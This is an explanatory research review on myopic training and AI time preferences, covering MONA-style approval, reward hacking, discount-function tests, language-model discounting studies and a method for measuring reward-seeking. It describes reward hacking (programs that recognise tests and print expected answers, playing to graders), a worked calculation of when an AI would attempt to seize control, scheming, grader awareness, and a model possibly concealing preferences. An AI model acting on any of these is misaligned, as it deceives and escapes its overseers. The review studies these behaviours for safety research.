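Heath tried replacing perfect approval with a learned overseer. One simple classifier estimated the chance of intended behavior, another estimated the chance of hacking, and Heath used the difference as the approval. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. The lack of hacking is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The runs also lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and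 Heath ran most settings only once.

### Whether approval only moves the problem

Richard Ngo, whose objection Filan put to Lindner, argues that an overseer judges a step by imagining where it leads. If the overseer wrongly imagines a good outcome, *MONA* will reward every step of a harmful plan, much as ordinary training would. The overseer's job is also harder than in ordinary training, where an agent that sends an email can be rewarded once the reply arrives. Under *MONA*, the overseer must judge the email itself. Waiting to see the whole run before scoring each step would make things worse, because an overseer fooled at the end would approve every step that led there.

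*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, finds that step-by-step rewards in general carry a similar burden. Designing them takes expertise and careful annotation, and each added component gives the system something new to exploit.

Defenders of approval reply that someone has to predict the long-term effects, because training can't run long enough to observe them. They would rather rely on the overseer's predictions than on those of an agent whose aims nobody can verify. A small error in an ordinary reward can make seizing resources the best plan, but under approval the overseer would have to approve each step of that plan. Lindner adds that the early steps of a hack usually look odd, so an overseer who doesn't recognise the hack will still tend to score them lower. Critics answer that the approvals aren't independent, because one mistaken forecast can lead the overseer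 to approve every step.

The reply works well against plans with strange first steps, such as blocking a camera. It works much less well when the overseer has the same blind spot at every step, and the frozen decision-maker in the loan experiment is close to such a case. Still, *MONA* removes a reason that ordinary training leaves the agent, which is to prepare a later hack that the overseer has not been persuaded to like.

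Approval may also encourage the long-term aims that a short horizon was supposed to prevent. In the report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith argues that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode, even when the training episodes are short. This concern applies to *MONA*, which rewards each step for its long-term usefulness.

Hacks that need only one step remain. In the test-writing task, a model could write a program that recognised each test and printed the expected answer, and Lindner said this sometimes happened. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained models on single replies, scored by another model. The scores kept rising while performance on a separate evaluation improved and then declined. Training on whole conversations gave similar curves, and the models used some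 of the same tricks, such as asking several questions at once. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people can catch one-step hacks more easily than hacks that take many steps, as long as designers keep each step small enough to judge.

### A cube on a desk, specified three ways

Developers can describe in writing a preference that would be awkward to build from rewards. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that some unintended preferences take little to satisfy, and that refusing to satisfy them needlessly turns an AI into an adversary. It recommends that developers consider satisfying them as long as the AI isn't caught behaving dangerously and doing so doesn't make the AI less useful or its aims more ambitious.

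In a 2026 forum discussion of this idea, a commenter suggested giving an AI such a preference on purpose. The AI would value the time that a tungsten cube spends on the desk of "Dario", presumably Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. With t in years, its utility would be

∫₀^∞ e^(−0.231t) × [1 if the cube is on the desk at time t, otherwise 0] dt

The half-life is three years, so half of the possible value comes in the first three years, which the commenter took to be the deployment period. The commenter calls this a 21% annual discount rate because the weight falls by 21% each year. The rate is 26% by the economist's definition.

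The commenter saw two advantages in an AI with a preference about a cube over one that wants immediate reward. Developers could satisfy the cube preference without affecting training or deployment, and it is clearer how much the AI values a given future. But training may make AIs want reward anyway, and a preference for reward is probably easier to create. The commenter guessed that this second difficulty was decisive.

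If the cube stays on the desk forever, its total value is 1/0.231, or about 4.33. Suppose the AI is sure that the cube will stay for three years and assigns probability r to it staying forever after that. Cooperating is then worth 2.16 × (1 + r). Suppose the AI could instead try to seize control immediately, keeping the cube forever if it succeeds and losing it at once if it fails. The attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above (1 + r)/2. This threshold is 50% if the AI expects to lose the cube after deployment (r = 0), and 95% if r is 0.9. Because the AI values the cube's presence after year three, the developers' promise affects its choice, and it has a reason to seize control if it doesn't believe them.

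A fixed three-year deadline would make cooperation worth 3, the maximum, so the AI would gain nothing by seizing control. But with a month left, the developers could give or withhold only a thirty-sixth of the original value, and after the deadline they could offer nothing. Under discounting, half of the remaining value always lies in the next three years.

The AI could also prefer the shortest time T to the *first* cube. If a cube is already on the desk, T is 0 and no action can change it. If the desk is empty, developers could promise a cube as a reward for finishing a job, which would give the AI a reason to finish quickly or to order a cube itself. If the AI minimises the expected wait, the description of its preference also needs a rule for the case where no cube ever arrives.

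| Specification | Clock | Event | Tail | Once satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted time with the cube | Whether year 0 stays at deployment or moves with the present | What counts as the cube, and as the desk if Dario gets a new one | Half the value comes after year three | The AI still has a reason to guard the cube |
| Three-year deadline | When the three years begin, and whether a copy of the AI starts again | The same questions | No value after year three | The AI guards the cube until the deadline, then has no stake in it |
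| Time to the first cube | When the wait begins | Whether a replica, or one second on the desk, is enough | No limit unless the designer adds one | The AI has no further stake in the cube |

None of the three descriptions specifies what the AI should do when it has nothing left to gain from the cube. It will then act on whatever other aims it learned in training, which may have a much longer horizon.

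## Checking which time preference a system has

A designer who specifies a deadline may still get an agent that discounts, because training and written descriptions are consistent with more than one time preference. One way to check is to offer the agent options that these preferences rank differently. In this table, steps are counted from the agent's first choice, and the minimum-time agent is waiting for its next reward.

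| Choice | Discounting, γ = 0.9 | Deadline, H = 10 | Minimum-time | Sooner-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at step 5, or 2 at step 5 | The 2 | The 2 | Indifferent | The 2 |
| 1 at step 3, or 1 at step 8 | Step 3 | Indifferent | Step 3 | Step 3 |
| 1 at step 2, or 2 at step 8 | The 2 | The 2 | The 1 | The 1 |
| 1 at step 2, or X at step 12 | X, once it passes 2.9 | Always the 1 | Always the 1 | Always the 1 |
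| 1 at step 2, or 2 at step 12, asked again at step 2 | The 1 both times | The 1, then the 2 if the deadline moves | The 1 both times | The 1 both times |
| 1 at step 10, or an even chance of 1 at step 1 or step 19 | Gamble | Certain date | Indifferent | Gamble |

In the fourth row, moving a reward from step 2 to step 12 multiplies its discounted value by 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so the discounting agent waits if X is above 2.9. The agent with the deadline never waits, because X arrives two steps too late. The fifth row tests whether that deadline moves. After two steps, the reward of 2 is ten steps away, which is within a moving deadline but still too late for a fixed one.

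If we know the agent has one of these four preferences, three of the choices are enough to identify which one. Raising X identifies the discounter. Of the other three, only the deadline agent waits for the reward of 2 at step 8, and the timing lottery distinguishes the remaining two.

An indifferent agent still has to choose something, so the tester can't detect indifference from a single choice. The tester has to improve each option slightly in turn and check whether the agent chooses the improved one each time. A deadline agent takes 1.01 at step 8 over 1 at step 3. In the last row, a minimum-time agent takes the certain date if that date moves from step 10 to step 9, and the gamble if that date moves to step 11.

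### What a refusal shows

If an agent gives up a reward at step 2 for one at step 12, that single choice shows that it doesn't have a ten-step deadline, unless the choice was a mistake. Refusing the later reward is much weaker evidence that it does have one. An agent that takes 1 at step 2 over 1,000 at step 12 could have a deadline, but it could also be discounting with any γ below 0.5. If it turns down a million, that limit falls to 0.25. No finite offer lowers the limit to 0, so refusals alone can't rule out discounting.

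A tester can learn more by finding the longest delay the agent will accept. With γ = 0.9, a discounting agent that could have a reward of 1 now will wait up to 6 steps for a reward of 2 and up to 65 steps for a reward of 1,000. An agent with a ten-step deadline will wait up to 10 steps for either. Each question can halve the remaining range, so about ten questions cover every delay up to 1,000 steps.

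Even a cutoff that doesn't move as the offer grows has other possible explanations. The agent's weights might fall at step 10 to a billionth instead of zero, in which case only an offer above a billion would reveal the difference. Or the agent might treat every reward above 2 as worth 2, so raising the offer changes nothing. The second possibility is easy to check by giving the agent a choice between 2 and 1,000 on the same date.

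Real systems also make mistakes, so the tester has to repeat each offer. If an agent refuses the same offer in 300 independent trials, the tester can be 95% confident that it accepts that offer less than 1% of the time. This result would be enough for a designer if the offer were as large as anything a harmful scheme could bring, but a tester can't actually offer an agent control of a company to see whether it would wait.

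### Watching an agent whose rewards are unknown

In these examples, the tester sets the size and date of every reward. An observer who can only watch an agent has to infer its rewards from its behavior, a task called inverse reinforcement learning. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, ask how much an observer can learn this way from unlimited data. They assume the observer already knows the agent's discount function. One of the functions they cover, "bounded planning", is a deadline.

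The observer also has to know how the agent deals with its own changes of mind. In one example, a hyperbolic discounter plans to join a gym and then exercise, but once it has joined, it would rather go home. If it sticks to its original plan, it exercises. A naive agent doesn't foresee the change, so it joins and then goes home, while a sophisticated agent foresees it and never joins. The rewards and the discount function are the same in all three cases.

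Skalse and Abate's main result is that an agent's behavior doesn't determine its rewards well enough to predict what it would do with a different discount function. For any reward function, another one produces the same behavior under the original discount function but different behavior under the new one. This holds in nearly every environment where episodes always end, provided the two discount functions discount a one-step delay by different amounts. A deadline of one step or more doesn't reduce a reward delayed by one step, while γ = 0.9 reduces it by a tenth, so the result applies to this pair.

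Suppose an agent with a deadline is indifferent between two routes. Both might give a reward of 12 immediately, or one might give 12 immediately and the other 6 now and 6 at the next step. The ambiguity arises because both routes total 12 in either case, so the agent behaves the same way. An agent with γ = 0.5 would be indifferent in the first case, but in the second it would value the routes at 12 and 9.

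Inferring both the reward function and the discount function is harder, and Skalse and Abate do not attempt it. Pitis showed that for any discount factor γ, one can construct rewards that make the same behavior optimal. Choice tests avoid much of this problem, but the tester still doesn't know how much more the agent values a reward of 2 than a reward of 1.

### Bad forecasts that look like impatience

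An agent that doesn't discount future rewards can still behave as if it does. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) models an agent that is perfectly patient but forecasts badly. The agent estimates a future reward by combining a noisy impression of it with the average for rewards of that kind, and it relies more on the average when the impression is noisier.

Suppose the average is zero and the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay. The agent's estimate of a reward t steps away is then, on average, the true value multiplied by

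1/(1 + αt)

where α is the noise variance added per step, divided by the variance of the rewards themselves. This has the same form as hyperbolic discounting. With α = 0.1, a reward ten steps away counts for half its value. If better forecasting halves the noise variance, the same reward counts for two thirds, and at α = 0.01 it counts for 91%. A model that looks short-sighted could therefore look patient after an upgrade, even though its preferences had not changed.

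Gabaix and Laibson point to an experiment with monkeys. In an abstract choice task on a computer, the monkeys acted as if they discounted rewards by 10% a second. When the task had the same timing but resembled foraging, they discounted very little. The experimenters concluded that the monkeys had trouble understanding the first task.

For an AI agent, the simplest check is to state the size and date of every reward exactly, which leaves little to forecast. If the agent then waits, its earlier impatience probably came from poor foresight. A tester can also offer rewards that are worse than usual. Suppose rewards of some kind average 1 and the agent is offered one worth 0.2. With α = 0.1 and a delay of ten steps, a poor forecaster's average estimate is 0.6, because the noise pulls the estimate towards 1. It therefore overvalues the distant reward, whereas a true discounter values it at less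 than 0.2.

An agent's willingness to bind its later self is a weaker clue. Gabaix and Laibson's agent changes its mind as dates approach because its information has improved, so it has no wish to commit in advance. A sophisticated hyperbolic discounter might give up some reward to commit, but a naive one wouldn't. An agent that refuses that trade could therefore be either a bad forecaster or a naive discounter.

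### What language models choose

Studies that ask language models to choose between money now and money later have produced widely different results. *LLM economicus?* (2024) found that every model it tested discounted more steeply than people do. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a 27-question test designed for people and found that two Qwen models, a Gemini and a Claude discounted less steeply. They gave a payment t days away a weight of 1/(1 + kt) and fitted k, which was between 0.0016 and 0.0025 for these models, compared with 0.013 for people. A payment therefore loses half its value in 400 to 625 days for the models and in 77 days for people.

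*EconEvals* (2025) asked 16 models to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. It asked each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options in half of the trials. The interest rates that best fitted the answers ranged from 3.8% a year for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At those rates, delaying a reward halves its present value after about 18 and 6 years, respectively. Most models answered fairly consistently. Giving the user any of 36 names made no significant difference in the six models tested for this.

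These rates look like ordinary interest rates, though, so a model with no time preference of its own could give the same answers because they are sound financial advice. When the prompt stated what rate the user wanted, the models chose correctly at least 94% of the time. So *EconEvals* may have measured what the models assume about users.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) measured the shape of models' discount curves. It asked models to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months, and estimated the later amount that each model valued the same as $1,000 now. GPT-4o's choices fitted a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential one poorly, and the hyperbolic fit was generally better for larger models. The smooth curve suggests that GPT-4o has no deadline within five years, at least when it answers questions about money. The main analysis left out models whose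 answers gave no consistent curve.

Inconsistency is common. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied the delay and the extra payment for waiting, and most models' choices did not respond to them as discounting predicts. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found something similar when they ran the test in the table's fourth row, raising the later payment to as much as 20 times the immediate one. Qwen3-4B switched to the later payment at some point on 26 of 27 questions when it answered directly, but on only 10 when it first wrote out its reasoning.

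In one of the refusals, the model took $31 today over $620 in a week. A discounter would make that choice only if its half-life, the delay that halves a payment's value, were under about 1.6 days, yet the model's direct answers to the original questions had implied a half-life of 400 days. Its written reasoning repeated stock phrases about immediate access to money. The refusals are better evidence that the model had no stable preference than that it had a very short deadline, although taken alone they would strongly suggest the deadline.

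The order of the options can also create an apparent preference. In another of the team's tests, models chose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the later payment every time it was listed second, but only 23% of the time it was listed first. Its overall rate of 62% would look like mild patience if the order were ignored.

The same test came closest to measuring a deadline preference, because most of its prompts included a time limit. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 960 prompts to each of 30 models. With a limit of one, two or five years, only the six-month payment could arrive in time. Claude Opus 4.7 always chose that payment, and GPT-5.4 nearly always did. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the small model the team studied most closely, chose the ten-year payment about half the time, usually taking whichever option was listed first.

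The Claude models switched abruptly to the later payment when the limit reached ten years. Rios-Sialer and colleagues think the models followed a crude rule, "under ten years means short-term", instead of reasoning about what could arrive in time. But a real deadline preference would produce the same switch, since the later payment always arrived at ten years. Moving that payment to seven years would distinguish the two explanations. The team has better evidence of a crude rule in the smaller Claude models, whose choices depended on the order of the options when the limit was 20 or 50 years.

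### Waiting minute by minute

Asking an agent once about a delay is a different test from making it wait. In *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026) adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for two. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite could take a reward of 1 at any minute or wait about 20 minutes for a reward of 2. The time was simulated, and the model received a message at each step with the number of minutes elapsed.

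Over 19,200 runs, the model waited to the end 75.9% of the time and took the smaller reward at the first opportunity 12.5% of the time. In nearly all the remaining runs, roughly 12% of the total, it waited for a while and then took the smaller reward. None of the preferences in the table explains this change from waiting to taking the smaller reward. The larger reward gets closer every minute, so an agent that thought it worth waiting for at the start has even more reason to wait later.

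How long the model waited depended heavily on the character the researchers assigned to it. In any given minute, the odds of giving in were 66 times higher when the model played a child than when it played an adult. When the researchers assigned neither an age nor a taste for sweets, the model almost always waited to the end. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) proposes measuring this flexibility as the difference between a model's choices under future-oriented and present-oriented prompts. In the paper's tests, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later options when the prompt encouraged it. A tester therefore has to check a model with the instructions and role it will have in use.

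Examining a model's internal activity doesn't yet settle which time preference it has. Rios-Sialer and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, and it could tell short-term from long-term options with 99.2% accuracy at the 26th layer. But adding a signal at that layer had only a weak effect on the model's choices, while adding it at the 22nd layer multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by up to 3.4. So the layer where information about time is easiest to read isn't the one where it most influences the model's choices.

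### Giving up the next token for later ones

For a language model, the shortest horizon is a single token. When a model is trained to predict existing text, its predictions don't change the text, so it isn't rewarded for making later tokens easier to predict. Training could still produce a model that chooses tokens to make later ones easier to predict when it writes its own text.

A tester could check a model's time preference with artificial text. Suppose a sentence continues with word A 60% of the time and word B 40% of the time, and the text after B is much easier to predict. A model that minimizes only its next-token loss (the usual measure of prediction error) gives B a probability of 40%. Giving B 50% instead would raise the average loss on that token from 0.673 to 0.693, but the model would then produce the easier continuation more often when it generates text.

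The excess could have another cause, such as a habit of overusing B. To rule this out, the tester would train a second model on text in which the continuations after B are as hard to predict as those after A. If the excess disappears, the easier predictions after B probably caused it. A model that passes the test may still acquire longer-term aims from later reinforcement learning on whole answers, which strengthens early tokens according to how the answer turns out.

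### Whether the system wants the reward at all

Testing when an agent wants its reward only makes sense if the agent wants the reward at all. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research developed a way to measure reward-seeking, which they define as changing behaviour to suit what the model believes its grader rewards. In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, but the model answers 4 after a stray block of data suggests that a grader rewards even numbers.

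Claims in a prompt are an unreliable way to test this, because a model may suspect that they are false. The team therefore changes the model's beliefs through training. They take two copies of a model and train each on invented articles, papers and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, graders reward a certain style of code while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. The second copy's documents reverse the two. The measure is

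grader gap = rate of the style in the first copy − rate of the style in the second

If the first copy uses the style 90% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points. If the test didn't set the grader against another authority, a model might adopt the style simply because it had read about it or assumed the user wanted it too.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on, while gaps between other authorities stayed small. They also tested honesty with tasks the model could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early version's did.

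The researchers checked the measure on a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. Its grader gap averaged 86 points on one coding style, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed much less in a second cheating model, consistent with Redwood's view that this model had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

A large gap doesn't show that a model is short-sighted, because Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately includes models that seek reward as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to a long-term goal. Their experiments didn't vary the delay, but the method could be adapted to do so. One copy's documents could state that graders score one style immediately and give the other a score twice as high a month later. The second copy's documents would swap the styles. The tester would then train new pairs with larger and larger delayed scores. A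 discounting model should eventually switch to the style with the delayed score, while a model with a deadline of less than a month should not switch however large that score becomes.

### Finding the price of a delay

Redwood Research proposes a procedure that uses real payments, for developers who want to satisfy an AI's cheap preferences. It works on one task at a time. The developer offers the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment and a gamble with a high chance, such as 99%, of getting whatever cheap thing it wants most. If the AI loses the gamble, it gets a neutral outcome, such as no payment. The developer adjusts the guaranteed payment until the AI is roughly indifferent between the two options. The gamble represents misbehavior that might succeed, and the guaranteed payment represents cooperation.

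Redwood tried a version of this twice with Claude Opus 4.6, using a short question about American history as the task. In the first trial, the model could have $50 donated to a charity of its choice, plus $5 for good work, or take a 90% chance of anything it wanted costing up to $50. The offer was flawed because the guaranteed option was at least as good as the gamble. The model chose the donation but said it doubted it had stable preferences. In the second trial, Redwood raised the gamble's limit to $60, so its expected value was about $54, close to the guaranteed option. This time the model denied having such preferences and declined to choose. Redwood is unsure how far to believe these answers, since the model may have thought admitting to such preferences would look bad.

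The procedure could measure time preferences if the developer replaced the gamble with a delay. The AI would choose between a payment now and 100 later, and the developer would adjust the immediate payment until the AI was indifferent. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, that payment is 90 for a delay of one step, 35 for ten steps and 12 for twenty. With a ten-step deadline, it is 100 for delays of up to ten steps and 0 for longer ones. Under a minimum-time or sooner-first preference, the AI would choose even a tiny immediate payment over 100 after any delay.

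Mistrust could distort these prices. If the AI thinks there is a 1% chance each week that the developer will abandon the promise, it will act as if it had γ = 0.99 per week. It is easier to correct for a fixed doubt, such as an expectation that the developer will break one promise in ten whatever the delay. The developer can postpone both payments, for example to one day and eleven days, so that the doubt affects both equally. Redwood recommends that developers keep their promises even in experiments, partly for this reason.

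### Real payoffs and changing preferences

Most of the money in the language-model experiments was imaginary, and a model has no obvious use for real money either. A hypothetical choice may show what the model thinks a sensible person would do rather than what it prefers itself. Redwood therefore prefers real choices during ordinary work, but it notes that some preferences can't be tested repeatedly without deceiving the model. A developer can't honestly offer to store a model's weights permanently in one trial and to delete them in the next, because it can't do both. For these preferences, and for payoffs as large as a takeover, testers have to rely on hypothetical questions or the model's own reports.

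A model may also choose differently when it suspects that someone is grading it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes.

A test result can also go out of date. Redwood warns that short-sighted preferences may be unstable during deployment and give way to longer-term ones. It also suggests that further training could make an AI harder to satisfy with small payments, and recommends measuring the right payment again from time to time. Testers would need to recheck a deadline too, by repeating their questions on copies that have been working for weeks and still have the notes and memories they built up.

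If a copy has become more patient, the tester can find out why by comparing its answers to two kinds of question. One kind states every payoff and date, and the other requires the agent to predict what a plan will bring. If only the second set of answers has changed, the agent has probably become better at predicting. If the first set has changed too, its time preference has probably shifted.
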